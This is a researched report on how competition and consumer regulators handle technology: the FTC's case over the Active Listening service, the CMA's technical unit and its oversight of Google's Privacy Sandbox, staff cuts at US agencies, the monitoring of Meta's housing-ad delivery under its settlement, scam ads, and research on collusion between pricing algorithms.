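The FTC still pursues plain lies. Cox Media Group, a media and marketing company, and two smaller firms sold local businesses a service called Active Listening. They said it used AI to pick up conversations near people's phones and other smart devices, then showed those people relevant ads. According to the FTC, the service used no voice data. The firms bought email lists from data brokers and resold them at a large markup, and the ads did not reliably reach the areas customers had chosen.

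The firms had also claimed that consumers had opted in, on the grounds that people accept terms of service when they download an app. The FTC said that accepting those terms was not consent to having one's home recorded. If the product had worked as advertised, collecting voice data on that basis would itself have broken the law.

The FTC made the three orders final on 26 August 2026. The firms must pay $930,000 to compensate Cox's customers, with $880,000 coming from Cox and $25,000 from each of the other two. The Supreme Court's ruling did not prevent these payments because the firms agreed to make them. The orders subject Cox to twenty years of oversight, according to PPC Land's *Cox Media Group faces 20 years of FTC oversight* (2026), and each future violation could cost up to $53,088.

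## Building technical units, 2011 to 2026

Competition and consumer agencies have traditionally hired lawyers and economists. They could demand a company's data, but did not always know what to ask for or whether an engineer's answer was complete. The FTC once solved a similar problem by consulting outside experts. In the 1930s, when it suspected a false claim in a radio advertisement, it asked for a product sample and formula, then consulted bodies such as the Food and Drug Administration, according to the FTC's *A Century of Technological Evolution at the Federal Trade Commission*. By 2023 it had decided that consulting outside experts case by case was no longer enough.

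The FTC has had a chief technologist post since 2011 but has not always filled it. The FTC's *Organization Chart* (2020) shows the post vacant in January 2020. In February 2023 the agency created an Office of Technology, whose first priority was to help with investigations and lawsuits. Popular Science's *The FTC is trying to get more tech-savvy* reported that the office would hire about 12 people, roughly doubling the number of technologists to about two dozen. The agency had some 1,200 staff in all.

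Other authorities had started earlier. The Dutch authority hired its first data scientist in 2016 and had about 20 by June 2022. France set up a five-person digital economy unit in January 2020, and Australia's ACCC, which won the Trivago case, had a data analysis unit of 19 people. Canada's Competition Bureau created a digital enforcement branch, and the European Commission's competition department formed a unit for intelligence and data analysis in October 2021. The CMA's Data, Technology and Analytics unit, launched in February 2019, had almost 50 people by June 2022. About 25 of them worked on cases, alongside about 100 economists.

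These figures come from *The technology-led transformation of competition and consumer agencies* by Hunt (2022), the founder and head of the CMA's unit. Hunt also describes the unit's daily work, which few agencies have done in such detail.

### Five kinds of work

Hunt divides the work into five roles. He has no doubt that the first, expert advice on individual cases, achieves the most per person. One specialist who knows how such systems usually work can tell the rest of the team what to ask for. In a study of digital advertising that began in 2019, a data engineer who already understood online tracking proposed investigating a new area and wrote the appendix on it, which later case teams also used. In an investigation of Meta's use of advertising data, a data scientist who had worked in technology firms opened lines of inquiry that the team would otherwise have missed. Specialists also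 attended meetings with companies, and sometimes recognised on the spot that a company's technical account was misleading.

The second role is collecting and analysing data. For the advertising study, the CMA obtained every search that people in the UK made on Google and Bing in one week. The companies scrambled the text, so staff could not read the searches but could still tell when both engines had received the same one. Bing had received only 0.95% of the rarest 30% of Google's searches, while Google had received more than 30% of Bing's rare searches. This led the team to consider making Google share search and click data with competitors.

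The unit also built software for the CMA's own staff, such as a portal that checks whether merging companies have submitted documents in the right format. Its behavioural scientists studied how website design affects customers, for instance when a subscription renews automatically. The fifth role was research on new technology, including a January 2021 paper on the harms algorithms can cause.

Early in the pandemic, the CMA received more than 15,000 complaints in its busiest week, far more than staff could read. Its technical unit wrote software to identify the company and problem in each complaint, and the results led to several consumer cases.

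Hunt was judging his own unit, and he supports his ranking of the roles with examples rather than measurements. The ranking is still plausible, because one or two people can advise on a case, while a large data analysis takes a team. He admits that software projects took longer to become useful, partly because they needed feedback from colleagues who had cases to finish. He thinks the unit should have shown those colleagues rougher versions earlier.

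### Hiring and organising technologists

Hiring was easier than Hunt had expected. The unit advertised many posts at once, set coding tests, and stressed the public importance of the work and the chance to see data that no other organisation could obtain. This appealed most to people early in their careers. Managers were much harder to find, because few people combine technical knowledge, leadership and an ability to learn competition law.

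His biggest surprise was that most data scientists and engineers would rather write code than work on cases about Google and Facebook, where much of the work is reading and discussing documents. So he created a separate "technology insight" team for people who understood the technology and liked that sort of work. Some came from law or economics, and some already worked at the CMA. This team usually dealt with a case first, then called in the programmers if there was something to program.

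The unit reported to the chief economist, whose staff already worked closely with case teams and could help the newcomers learn how the agency worked. It employed project managers so that data scientists did not have to do that job, and ran its own cloud computing platform so that office IT rules did not block their tools. When choosing cases, it also considered whether the work would interest the staff, because bored technologists might leave.

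Even so, the unit was stretched. It was involved in almost all the CMA's digital cases but gave more than a little of its time to only two or three.

### Google's Privacy Sandbox

One of those cases concerned third-party cookies, small files that let a company recognise the same browser on different websites. If you look at a tent on a camping shop's website and then read the news, an advertising company with content on both sites can use its cookie to recognise you as the person who looked at the tent. Websites earn a lot from advertising based on this tracking. The CMA's technologists analysed an experiment in which Google had disabled these cookies for some users, and estimated that publishers' advertising revenue fell by about 70%.

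Google planned to remove third-party cookies from Chrome, its web browser, and replace them with a set of tools called the Privacy Sandbox. Chrome would work out a user's interests from their browsing history. Advertisers would learn that someone had seen an advertisement and then bought the product, without learning who it was, because Chrome would combine and delay the reports and add random errors.

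The CMA opened an investigation in January 2021, before Google had removed the cookies. According to CMA (2025), the regulator feared that Google would still be able to track users when its competitors could not. It also feared that Chrome would take over functions that rival advertising companies performed, in a way outsiders could not check, and that users would have too little say over their data.

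By June 2022 three technologists were on the case team, about one in eight of the technologists available for cases. They attended the main meetings with Google, explained the proposals to colleagues, and worked with economists on how to test the new tools. Hunt concedes that a lawyer or economist could have understood the technology, but thinks it would have taken them much longer.

In February 2022 the CMA accepted binding commitments from Google and ended the investigation without deciding whether Google had broken the law. Google promised to consult other companies, involve the CMA and the UK's privacy regulator in the design, and avoid favouring its own advertising business. It also agreed to wait before removing the cookies so that the CMA could decide whether to reopen the case. ING Bank, which Google appointed with the CMA's approval, monitored some of the promises with help from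 a technical expert. The CMA's *Investigation into Google’s ‘Privacy Sandbox’ browser changes* records that the bank's first report raised no concerns. By early 2025 the bank had not reported any breach of the promises it was monitoring.

The CMA published guidance in 2022 and 2023 so that advertising companies and publishers would run comparable tests of Google's new tools, and it would not have to rely on Google's own tests. The companies' tests, run mostly between late 2023 and mid-2024, suggested that publishers would earn materially less with the new tools than with cookies.

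In July 2024 Google dropped its plan to remove the cookies and said it would ask users to choose instead. In April 2025 it dropped the plan to ask users too. It then asked the CMA to release it from its promises. All 15 respondents to the CMA's consultation objected, many because they feared Google might change its mind again. The CMA replied that it had no evidence of any such plan, and released Google on 17 October 2025. The same day, Google announced it was retiring several of the tools.

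CMA (2025) says its oversight protected competition by ensuring that Google did not design the tools to favour its own services. That is a fair claim about the design process, but the limits on Google's use of data would have started only when it removed the cookies, so they never took effect. The case also set no legal precedent, and if Google revives the plan, the CMA will have to start again.

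The effort gave the CMA an early and detailed view of a change that affected a very large market. Hunt estimated that advertisers spent at least $150 billion a year on this kind of advertising through Chrome. The CMA had a formal role in the design thirteen months after opening its case, whereas the European Commission took almost seven years from opening its shopping case to fining Google. The tests also gave the CMA evidence beyond Google's assurances and competitors' complaints. The results may have influenced Google's decision to abandon the removal, which came soon after most of the testing was due to finish, but the timing alone is not enough to establish that.

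The oversight took a lot of work. Google and the CMA both published quarterly reports, and other companies commented on them. AdExchanger's *The CMA Wants To Wash Its Hands Of The Privacy Sandbox* summed it up as "a lot of people were writing a lot of reports". Chrome still supports the cookies whose removal was supposed to protect users' privacy.

### The March 2024 meeting and the cuts that followed

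On 25 and 26 March 2024, technologists from more than 20 agencies met at the FTC. The International Competition Network, a forum for competition authorities, calls this their first global meeting in *Building Digital Capacity to Strengthen and Support Law Enforcement Agencies*. According to the FTC, 24 authorities signed a statement on the need for more technical expertise. They agreed that technologists should work closely with lawyers and economists, and that agencies should act before a harmful practice spreads. They also committed to sharing good practice, but the statement set no targets for hiring or spending.

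In the United States, the CFPB planned to place technologists across its main areas of work, and the EEOC said it would build more technical skill into enforcement, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Help wanted* (2024).

Less than eleven months later, on 13 February 2025, the CFPB dismissed more than 100 temporary and fixed-term employees. American Banker's *Trump officials fire dozens of Chopra's hires at CFPB* reports that they included technologists and that the agency's former director had hired most of the group. The Tech Oversight Project (2025), a campaign group, put the number of technologists at more than 20. Fixed-term contracts made these people easy to dismiss together. Erie Meyer, the chief technologist, whose team had worked on the spread of chatbots in consumer finance, among other things, had resigned six days earlier. She told Context (*Technologists among scores fired at consumer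 watchdog*) that the agency had fired all or nearly all of its technologists.

The Trump administration first tried to cut up to 90% of the CFPB's workforce, then proposed cutting about two-thirds, a plan that an appeals court blocked in June 2026 (Reuters, *US appeals court blocks Trump admin from enacting new plans to slash*, 2026). A month later, a judge approved an agreement between the agency and its union that puts mass layoffs on hold until the Senate confirms a permanent director (Berry, *CFPB job cuts frozen until a new director is confirmed*, 2026).

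The FTC's losses were smaller. In early 2025 it dismissed about a dozen employees, some of them from the Office of Technology, according to Nextgov/FCW's *FTC removes around a dozen staff* (2025). The division that enforces privacy law lost four of its 48 full-time staff between January and August (Hughes, *FTC’s privacy division saw less reduction than average from Trump personnel cuts*, 2025). Staffing across the agency fell from 1,292 in the 2024 financial year to 1,225 in 2025, and its funding fell about 10% in 2026, to $383.6 million, according to the FTC's history of its budget.

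The Office of Technology still exists, and the FTC's *Bureau Directors* lists an acting chief technology officer. But technologists no longer seem to be a priority. Andrew Ferguson, the chairman, wants nearly $45 million more for 2027 and told MLex (2026) that he needs it to pay for expensive lawsuits and to hire antitrust economists, lawyers and paralegals.

Steptoe's *Antitrust Lawyer Migrations* cites an estimate that the Justice Department's Antitrust Division also lost at least 86 lawyers and economists after the start of the second Trump administration. Technologists who stay may therefore have fewer colleagues to turn their findings into cases.

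Technical work has continued in Europe. The Commission has added the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency, whose researchers help it examine large platforms. In 2022 Hunt hoped to monitor public websites instead of waiting for complaints, and the CMA has come close to this by using AI agents to find its first consumer cases.

No agency can match the budgets of the firms it polices. In its *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Justification*, the FTC asks for $282.2 million to pay 1,183 staff, or about $239,000 each. In 2025 Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion in penalties and refunds over how it signed people up to Prime, which is more than six times the FTC's 2026 budget. By Hunt's estimate, advertisers spent more on display ads through Chrome in one day than the FTC now receives in a year. He thought regulators could still come fairly close to large technology firms in their methods,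 and that the bigger gap was in knowledge of the firms' own systems.

AI tools may help smaller teams do more. Canada's Competition Bureau uses a generative AI system called COMPASS to process large volumes of documents, according to May (2026), in *Generative AI Use by Competition Authorities*. An analysis that searched 300,000 transcripts of companies' calls with investors for signs of collusion reportedly led to inspections by the European Commission. But companies can use the same technology, and May warns that authorities that ignore it may fall further behind them. He also expects smaller authorities to have particular trouble finding the skills to adopt it. The CFPB now has a similar problem, since it dismissed the people best placed to choose such tools and check their results.

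## Discrimination in ad delivery and the Meta settlement, 2016 to 2026

The Fair Housing Act of 1968 bans discrimination in housing advertisements as well as in sales and rentals. For decades an illegal ad was easy to find because it appeared in a newspaper that anyone could buy. An online ad can be hidden from some people without containing any discriminatory wording, and those people don't know the ad exists.

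In October 2016 two reporters at ProPublica, a non-profit news organisation, bought a Facebook ad aimed at house hunters and excluded users with an "affinity" for African Americans, Asian Americans or Hispanic people. Facebook approved it within 15 minutes, according to Julia Angwin and Terry Parris Jr.'s *Facebook Lets Advertisers Exclude Users by Race* (2016). Facebook did not ask users their race, but it inferred these affinities from what they did on the site, such as the pages they liked. Facebook promised to fix the problem, but a year later ProPublica could still buy rental ads that excluded Black users, Spanish speakers and people interested in wheelchair ramps.

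Outside testing worked well here because any advertiser could open the menu that contained the exclusion option. In March 2019 Facebook settled with the National Fair Housing Alliance, a civil rights group, and others, agreeing to stop advertisers from targeting housing, job and credit ads by age, sex or postcode. The settlement addressed advertisers' choices, but Facebook also made its own choices about who saw each ad.

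### How delivery skewed the audience

An advertiser picks a target group but rarely has the budget to reach all of it. Facebook therefore holds an auction each time it has a chance to show someone an ad. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta’s Ad Delivery*, give the formula that decides the winner:

total value = advertiser's bid × estimated action rate + ad quality score

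The estimated action rate is Facebook's prediction of how likely a user is to do what the advertiser wants, such as click on the ad. Suppose Facebook predicts that 3% of men and 1% of women will click on an ad for a logging job. With a bid of 10 and a quality score of 0.05, the ad is worth 0.35 for a man and 0.15 for a woman. If competing ads are worth about 0.25, men will see the job and women mostly won't, even though the advertiser asked for both.

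Muhammad Ali, Piotr Sapiezynski and colleagues tested whether this happened in practice in *Discrimination through Optimization* (2019). They bought ads with the same budget and target audience but different content, so the advertiser's targeting could not explain any difference in who saw them.

Facebook reported viewers' sex and location but not their race, so the researchers used North Carolina's public voter records, which include race. They uploaded white voters from one set of regions and Black voters from another, which let them infer a viewer's race from the viewer's region. They also swapped the regions and ran ads again, in case the regions themselves affected the results.

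Ads for lumber industry jobs reached an audience that was 90% male and 72% white. The audience for supermarket cashier jobs was 85% female, and the audience for taxi company jobs was 75% Black. The racial mix of the audience for housing ads also varied with the property advertised.

The researchers tested whether Facebook was merely following differences in how users clicked on the ads. They made some pictures almost completely transparent, so that people saw a blank space while software could still read the image. Facebook still delivered the "male" and "female" pictures to different audiences. It must therefore have been classifying the images automatically, and the skew did not depend on how viewers responded to the pictures.

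The skew could have arisen without anyone at Facebook intending it, and the predictions may have been accurate. Accuracy alone would not settle whether the delivery was lawful under the disparate impact test, because accurate predictions can still keep a group from hearing about homes. But the researchers could not see the predictions, and they had chosen some of their ads because they expected a strong skew.

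The US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) had charged Facebook with housing discrimination in March 2019, a few days before the paper came out. HUD already claimed in the charge that ad delivery could narrow an audience that the advertiser had kept broad. It then referred the case to the Justice Department, which sued on 21 June 2022. The lawsuit alleged that Meta, as Facebook was by then called, used information related to race and sex to predict which ads were relevant to whom, creating a gap between the people who were eligible to see a housing ad and the people who saw it. Ali and colleagues had measured much the same gap by holding the eligible group constant and comparing who saw each ad.

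### The 2022 settlement

Meta settled the lawsuit the day it was filed. Reuters (2022) reported that Meta denied wrongdoing and paid a penalty of $115,054, the most the law allowed. Meta earned that much in about half a minute that year, so the settlement mattered for the changes it required.

Meta agreed not to offer housing advertisers any targeting options related to protected characteristics. It also stopped using Special Ad Audience for housing ads, according to the Justice Department's page on the case. This tool found users who resembled people the advertiser already knew. Meta had offered it after the 2019 settlement as a fairer replacement for an older tool, but an outside audit found that its audiences were still biased.

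The largest change was Meta's Variance Reduction System (VRS), a new program to correct the delivery of housing ads. The government could return to court if it judged the program inadequate. In January 2023 Meta and the government agreed on how to measure the program's results and what targets it had to meet.

The eligible audience is everyone who fits the advertiser's targeting and has seen at least one ad of any kind on Meta in the past 30 days. Meta first calculates what share of all the ads shown to these people went to each sex and each racial group, so people who see more ads count for more. The actual audience is the eligible people who saw the housing ad. Meta counts the impressions for each group, meaning the number of times it showed them the ad.

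Variance is the gap between the makeup of the eligible audience and that of the actual one. For each group, Meta takes the absolute difference between the group's shares of the two audiences, then adds up the differences and halves the total. If women make up 50% of the eligible audience and 58% of the actual one, men make up 50% and 42%. Both differences are 8 points, so the variance is (8 + 8) ÷ 2 = 8%. Meta would have to move 8% of all impressions from women to men to close the gap, and halving the total avoids counting those impressions twice.

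The agreement uses two thresholds, 10% and 5%, and this ad meets only the first. Coverage is the percentage of housing ads that fall within a threshold. If 813 out of 1,000 ads have a racial variance of 10% or less, coverage at that threshold is 81.3%. Meta uses four racial groups (Black, Hispanic, white and other) and estimates each user's race from surname and postcode, as lenders do.

The 10% threshold protects large groups better than small ones. Suppose Black users are 10% of an ad's eligible audience, but none of them see it and their impressions go to white users. The variance is (10 + 10) ÷ 2 = 10%, which passes, even though the adverse impact ratio that lenders calculate would be zero.

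### How the system changes who sees an ad

VRS starts when an advertiser declares that an ad is for housing. While the ad runs, the program repeatedly measures the ad's variance and adjusts Meta's bids on the advertiser's behalf. It multiplies the bid by a number above one for users whose group has seen too little of the ad, or below one for users whose group has seen too much. In the logging example, Meta would have to more than double its bid for the ad to reach women, since 10 × 2.1 × 0.01 + 0.05 = 0.26. Higher bids can correct the skew, but winning more expensive auctions uses up the budget faster.

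The part of the program that decides whether to raise or lower a bid receives the latest variance figures and an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises what Meta knows about the user, but not the user's race or sex. Lenders similarly keep race from the people who build their models. But Meta's program could hardly tell whose bids to raise if nothing in the embedding reflected race or sex, so it must use those traits indirectly.

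The targets rose in stages during 2023. Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2023) contains the first results, and the consulting firm's later reports contain the rest. These are the figures for housing ads with at least 300 impressions:

| Ads within the threshold | Target, Jan–Apr 2023 | Result, Jan–Apr 2023 | Target, from late 2023 | Result, Sept–Dec 2023 | Result, May–Aug 2024 |
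|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, 10% | 80.6% | 87.6% | 90.2% | 93.8% | 93.7% |
| Sex, 5% | 68.5% | 78.1% | 78.3% | 83.8% | 86.3% |
| Estimated race, 10% | 69.7% | 75.6% | 80.1% | 81.3% | 83.8% |
| Estimated race, 5% | 48.5% | 52.1% | 56.8% | 58.8% | 64.0% |

Meta met every target, though at the end of 2023 it was only 1.2 points above the target for race at the 10% threshold. These figures don't show how skewed the ads would have been without the program.

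### What the reviewer could check

Meta proposed Guidehouse as the independent reviewer and pays it, and the Justice Department consented to the choice. Facebook had also paid its earlier reviewer under the FTC order, but Guidehouse had a clearer job because it checked numerical targets instead of a general privacy programme. The Justice Department also published Guidehouse's reports, whereas the public saw only redacted versions of some of Facebook's privacy assessments.

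Every four months Meta sent Guidehouse a table with one row for each housing ad. It contained the numbers of eligible and actual impressions for each group and Meta's own variance figures. Guidehouse applied the agreed formula to these numbers, and its coverage figures matched Meta's exactly. This check would catch an arithmetic error or a false summary but not a mistake in the counts, because Meta had produced them and Guidehouse did not have the individual user records behind them.

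Guidehouse tested the earlier steps by inventing users and ads, having Meta process this synthetic data, and comparing Meta's output with its own. It looked closely at differential privacy, a technique that adds random errors to the counts so that nobody can work out an individual's race from them. Meta processed the same data 30 times, and the measured variance for one invented ad ranged from 2.9% to 26.3%. Average variance was 6.7% with the random errors and 5.0% without them.

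The errors usually made Meta look worse. An ad that matches its eligible audience perfectly has zero variance, so any error can only raise its measured variance. In the synthetic data, 54.2% of ads met the 5% threshold without the errors, and an average of 32.9% met it with them. But Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024), published that October, explains that the errors could also make Meta look better if many ads were just above a threshold, or if many had few impressions. Guidehouse ruled out the first possibility for the period it was reviewing and considered Meta's treatment of ads with few impressions reasonable.

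Meta measures a sample of the eligible audience for each ad, normally 6,000 users. While investigating Guidehouse's results on the synthetic data, Meta also found that the sampling software sometimes returned too few people. According to Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (March 2024), only 73.2% of samples in the last five weeks of 2023 were complete, and about one in ten had less than three-quarters of the people requested.

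Guidehouse concluded that the sampling fault did not affect the result. More than 99.7% of the samples had at least 385 users, enough to estimate a group's share to within five percentage points at the 95% confidence level. For smaller samples, it estimated how far the fault could have inflated coverage and found that Meta would still have met its targets. But Meta had sampling data only from 24 November, so Guidehouse had to assume that the previous twelve weeks were similar. A five-point margin of error is also large for testing whether an ad is within 5% of its target audience. By the summer of 2024 the software was returning at least three-quarters of the requested users in more than 99.9% of samples.

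Guidehouse could not have found the fault in the tables Meta sent it, because they did not show how many people Meta had sampled. Finding it required questions about how the system worked and Meta's willingness to investigate them. The Justice Department said that Meta had to provide any information needed to verify compliance and that the court would settle disputes. But in practice, as Imana and colleagues point out, Guidehouse had no direct access to Meta's internal data, did not run test ads and received no information about costs.

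### An evaluation that Meta did not pay for

Imana and colleagues, including Aleksandra Korolova, who had also worked on the 2019 experiment, ran their own test ads. They bought each ad twice, once with VRS and once without, and compared the audiences. They could not use real housing ads, because Meta requires advertisers to declare them. Instead, they advertised a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and a financial product, and falsely declared one copy of each to be for housing.

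The study again used North Carolina's voter records. Each audience had 30,000 people, with equal numbers of Black women, Black men, white women and white men. Each ad ran for 24 hours with a budget of $20. Six ads, three audiences and separate tests for race and sex gave 36 pairs.

Meta's Variance Reduction System did what the settlement required. In all 18 pairs that tested race, it brought racial variance from above 10% to below 10%, and in 15 of them to below 5%. It made less difference for sex, because variance by sex was already below 5% without it in 15 of those 18 pairs.

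These figures rely on an estimate of the eligible audience, because the researchers could not see that audience as Meta measures it. They averaged the audiences of all the ads that ran with VRS, so if VRS worked consistently, those ads would look fairly close to the estimate even if VRS was steering them towards slightly the wrong mix. The more convincing evidence is that ads as different as those for golf and a Black hair product ended up with similar audiences.

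On average, VRS also reduced the number of people who saw an ad by 9.82% and raised the cost of reaching a thousand of them by 12.02%. In four of the six tests of the hair product ad, both Black and white users saw less of it. In one of these, 268 fewer Black users and 36 fewer white users saw the ad. The settlement allows this because it sets targets only for the balance between groups. Meta could therefore meet them by showing an ad less to the favoured group without showing it more to anyone else, which researchers call levelling down.

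This is a real drawback, but it does not mean that VRS left the people it was supposed to help worse off. Without VRS, the hair product ad went mostly to Black users, so correcting it took impressions away from them. Black users might gain somewhat from VRS on a housing ad that would otherwise go mostly to white users, as some white users did in the hair product tests. The researchers could not buy undeclared housing ads to test this.

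They also found that variance counts impressions instead of people. If Meta showed an ad once each to 100 men and 100 times to the same woman, the audience would count as half female, and the variance would be zero if the target group was evenly split.

The other weakness is that every ad counts equally towards coverage, however many people see it. Meta may leave 19% of ads with more than 1,000 impressions outside the 10% threshold for race, and it can choose which ones. Using about 33,000 political ads as a stand-in, the researchers calculated that leaving out the 19% with the most impressions would exempt 78.9% of all impressions, compared with about 19% if the ads were chosen at random. They did not show that Meta had left out its largest ads, but the reviewer could check by comparing the number of impressions for ads that passed and ads that failed.

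As an alternative to VRS, the researchers split each $20 budget into four $5 campaigns, one for each combination of race and sex. This reached more people in every group at a lower cost. It would be hard to adopt for housing ads, because Meta would have to set a separate budget for each race, and the settlement bars it from offering housing advertisers such an option. The result still shows that the higher costs came from how Meta designed VRS, and that fairer delivery is not always more expensive.

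Meta had also chosen to apply VRS to job and credit ads, which the settlement did not cover. The researchers tested this by declaring the hair product ad as each type. Its audience was 43–44% Black when it was declared as a housing ad and 55–60% Black when it was declared as a job or credit ad, close to the 60–65% it reached with no correction. The test used only one ad, repeated on three audiences, but it suggests that VRS did much less where no agency had set a target.

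### The end of court oversight

Court oversight was due to last until 27 June 2026. The Justice Department's page on the case, last updated in January 2025, lists five Guidehouse reports, the latest covering ads up to August 2024. The page therefore has no results for the final 22 months of oversight.

It is unclear whether Meta has kept VRS running on housing ads since June, but it may well have, because the Fair Housing Act still applies and Meta had already built the program. Unless the two sides extended the agreement, though, Meta no longer has to meet the targets or report its figures to anyone, and the results for job and credit ads give reason to doubt that it would hold itself to the same standard. Another case like this one looks unlikely for now because federal agencies are giving up disparate impact. Researchers can still run paired ads, but they can't order Meta to change anything.

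### Ads for scams

The same delivery method can help scammers. Someone who posts a fake bank ad does not need to know who is likely to fall for it, because the platform's software tracks who responds and shows the ad to similar people. Consumer Reports' *Letter to FTC and state AGs re FB scams* (November 2025) cited a Reuters report that Meta staff had estimated the platform was involved in a third of successful scams in the United States. It also cited FTC data showing that people reported losing $1.9 billion in 2024 to scams that began on social media.

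The FTC began with warnings. In August, its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, threatened lawsuits and civil penalties against companies that knowingly ignored fraudulent ads, Miller (2026) reported in *US FTC chair warns social media companies over scam ads*. Ferguson said the agency had been working with the companies on the problem, but "it ain't getting fixed".

On 24 September 2026 the FTC (2026) asked for public comment on whether to update its rule against impersonating government agencies and businesses. It is considering changing the rule or taking other action against platforms whose ad optimisation may spread these scams, according to *FTC Seeks Public Comment on Updating Impersonation Rule* (2026). In its notice, the agency criticises platforms that "profit from optimizing online ads for third parties" whether or not the advertisers are legitimate, as quoted in MediaPost's *FTC Considers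 Requiring Online Ad Platforms Combat Fake Ads* (2026). It also says the companies "internalize the revenue but externalize the risk", as quoted in Law360's *FTC Eyes Tech Cos.' Profits In Fight Against Online Scam Ads*.

This is an early step, and the FTC has not yet proposed any wording. A rule would let the agency seek penalties for a first violation.

The main legal obstacle is Section 230, a 1996 law that generally protects online platforms from liability for what other people post. The think tank TechFreedom argues in *FTC's Platform Liability Rule Violates Section 230* that the FTC cannot make platforms liable in this way. The FTC's best answer is probably that the platform chose who would see the ad, even though the scammer wrote it. The Justice Department also treated delivery as Meta's own conduct in the housing case, but Meta settled, so no court ruled on the question.

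The FTC would also have to show how much optimisation adds to the harm. Researchers could hardly run real scam ads and count the victims, so the evidence would have to come from the platforms' delivery logs and internal experiments. The FTC could demand these with a 6(b) order.

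## Shared pricing software and collusion without an agreement, 2017 to 2026

By 2016 agencies had dealt with software that carried out agreements between people, as in the cartels among poster sellers on Amazon. Economists and competition lawyers were already worried about a harder case, in which software keeps prices high without any agreement. Suppose two shops each buy a program that learns from experience which prices earn the most. Whenever one program cuts its price, the other soon does the same, so both learn that they earn more by leaving prices alone. Customers then pay close to a cartel's price, but the shops' owners have never been in touch, so the Sherman Act's ban on agreements does not apply to them.

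### Simulated sellers

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, tested whether this could happen. They simulated two firms selling similar products, each with a program that chose among 15 prices. The programs used Q-learning, a simple method in which a program keeps a table of how much it expects each price to earn, now and later, given what both firms charged in the previous period. There are 15 × 15 = 225 combinations of past prices and 15 prices to choose from, so the table has 3,375 cells. The program updates one cell per period. With the settings the researchers studied most closely, the rule was:

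new estimate = 0.85 × old estimate + 0.15 × (profit this period + 0.95 × best estimate for the next period)

If the old estimate is 6, this period's profit is 0.32 and the best estimate for the next period is 6.4, the new estimate is 5.1 + 0.96 = 6.06. The programs began by picking prices at random and gradually relied more on their tables. Nobody programmed them to cooperate, and they had no way to communicate.

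The researchers measured the result with what they called the profit gain:

profit gain = (average profit − competitive profit) ÷ (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

A gain of 0 means that the firms earn what they would under full competition, and a gain of 1 means that they earn what they would if one monopolist owned them all. If two shops would each earn $100 a day in competition and $150 under a monopolist, a gain of 0.85 means that each earns $142.50. The programs' average gain was 0.85 with two firms, 0.64 with three and 0.56 with four.

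High prices alone could mean that the programs had learned badly. To check, the researchers forced one program to undercut the other for one period. The other program cut its price too, and both usually returned to the old prices within five to seven periods. Undercutting reduced the first program's profit by 3–4% on average and was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases. Programs without a memory, which could not react to a rival's price cut, priced almost competitively. The researchers concluded that the programs had learned to collude, with the threat of a price war keeping prices high.

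### Doubts about the simulations

At a typical setting, the programs needed about 850,000 periods to settle down, which is 97 years if a shop changes its prices once an hour. A company could train its program in a simulation first, but what a program learns with one partner transfers poorly to another. When Calvano and colleagues matched trained programs with new partners, the profit gain fell from 85% to about 20%. It then recovered most of the way in less than a tenth of the original learning time.

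Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, replied to the first objection by using a more modern learning method in the same simulated market. His programs could reach stable high prices in about 50,000 periods. In 36% of simulations, they had also learned punishments that made one-period cheating unprofitable. In the rest, cheating typically paid only a few hundredths of a percent. But if prices change hourly, 50,000 periods still take almost six years, and a firm cannot shorten the periods much if it has to wait to see how customers respond.

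Another objection is that the programs' apparent punishments do not deter cheating. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, trained 1,024 pairs of Q-learning programs and found the same high prices and the same reaction to undercutting. They then forced one program to raise its price, which a cartel member should welcome. In 960 of the 1,024 pairs, the other program cut its price, just as it had after an undercut. In nine pairs out of ten, the programs would have returned to their usual prices from any starting point. The most profitable way to cheat on each program raised the cheater's profit by 17.5% on average. The researchers concluded that the programs kept prices high because they had never tried that strategy, not because punishment made it unprofitable.

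The two teams' results conflict on this point, since Calvano and colleagues had calculated that their programs were on average only 0.2% short of the best possible response. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso used a somewhat different training schedule, though they also repeated their tests on five pairs trained the original way. Customers pay high prices in either case, but the disagreement affects which remedies might work. If the high prices depend on two particular programs having trained together, an agency might lower them by making one firm replace its program, at least until the new pair learned to coordinate.

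Much simpler software can also keep prices high. Many pricing programs estimate how sales respond to price and then choose the most profitable price. If two shops using programs that ignore competitors happen to raise prices together, neither loses many customers to the other, so both programs underestimate how much customers care about price. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) identifies conditions under which programs that estimate demand with a faulty model settle on high prices, without any punishment or threat. This may be more relevant to ordinary shops, because most commercial software does not seem to learn for itself. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) cites research in which 27% of companies selling repricing software reported that their algorithms learn for themselves.

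### German petrol stations

The best evidence from a real market comes from Germany, where petrol stations must report their prices to a public database. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) studied what happened after pricing software became widely available there in 2017.

No public record shows which stations bought the software, so the researchers inferred this from prices. Clark and Ershov (2023), who both worked on the study, explain the method in an article also called *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*. The researchers looked for sudden changes in how often a station changed its price, how quickly it reacted to competitors, and how strongly it responded to the oil price and to the weather. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these four measures changed most sharply within the same four weeks. About 20% of stations qualified,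 and most of them had changed in the summer of 2017, when vendors were promoting the software.

Adopters may have differed from other stations in ways that also affected their profits. For example, a station expecting new competition might buy the software and then see its margins fall because of that competition. The researchers therefore predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted, reasoning that headquarters sometimes helps stations pay for new technology. They estimated with this method that the software raised margins by about 15%.

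Stations with no competitor nearby gained nothing from the software, which suggests that the gains elsewhere did not come simply from better tracking of costs or demand. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose by almost 40%, but only if all of them adopted the software. Stations in those markets also became more likely to match a competitor's price cut immediately, but no more likely to match an increase.

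This is fairly strong evidence that the software weakened competition, but weaker evidence of how. The list of adopters is a guess, and if a brand's headquarters changed its pricing policy when it bought the software, the estimated effect of the software could include the effect of the policy. The estimates also changed considerably between versions of the work. An earlier working paper by Assad reported increases of 9% for stations with competitors and 28% where both stations in a two-station market adopted. But the pattern was the same each time, which is more reassuring than the exact figures.

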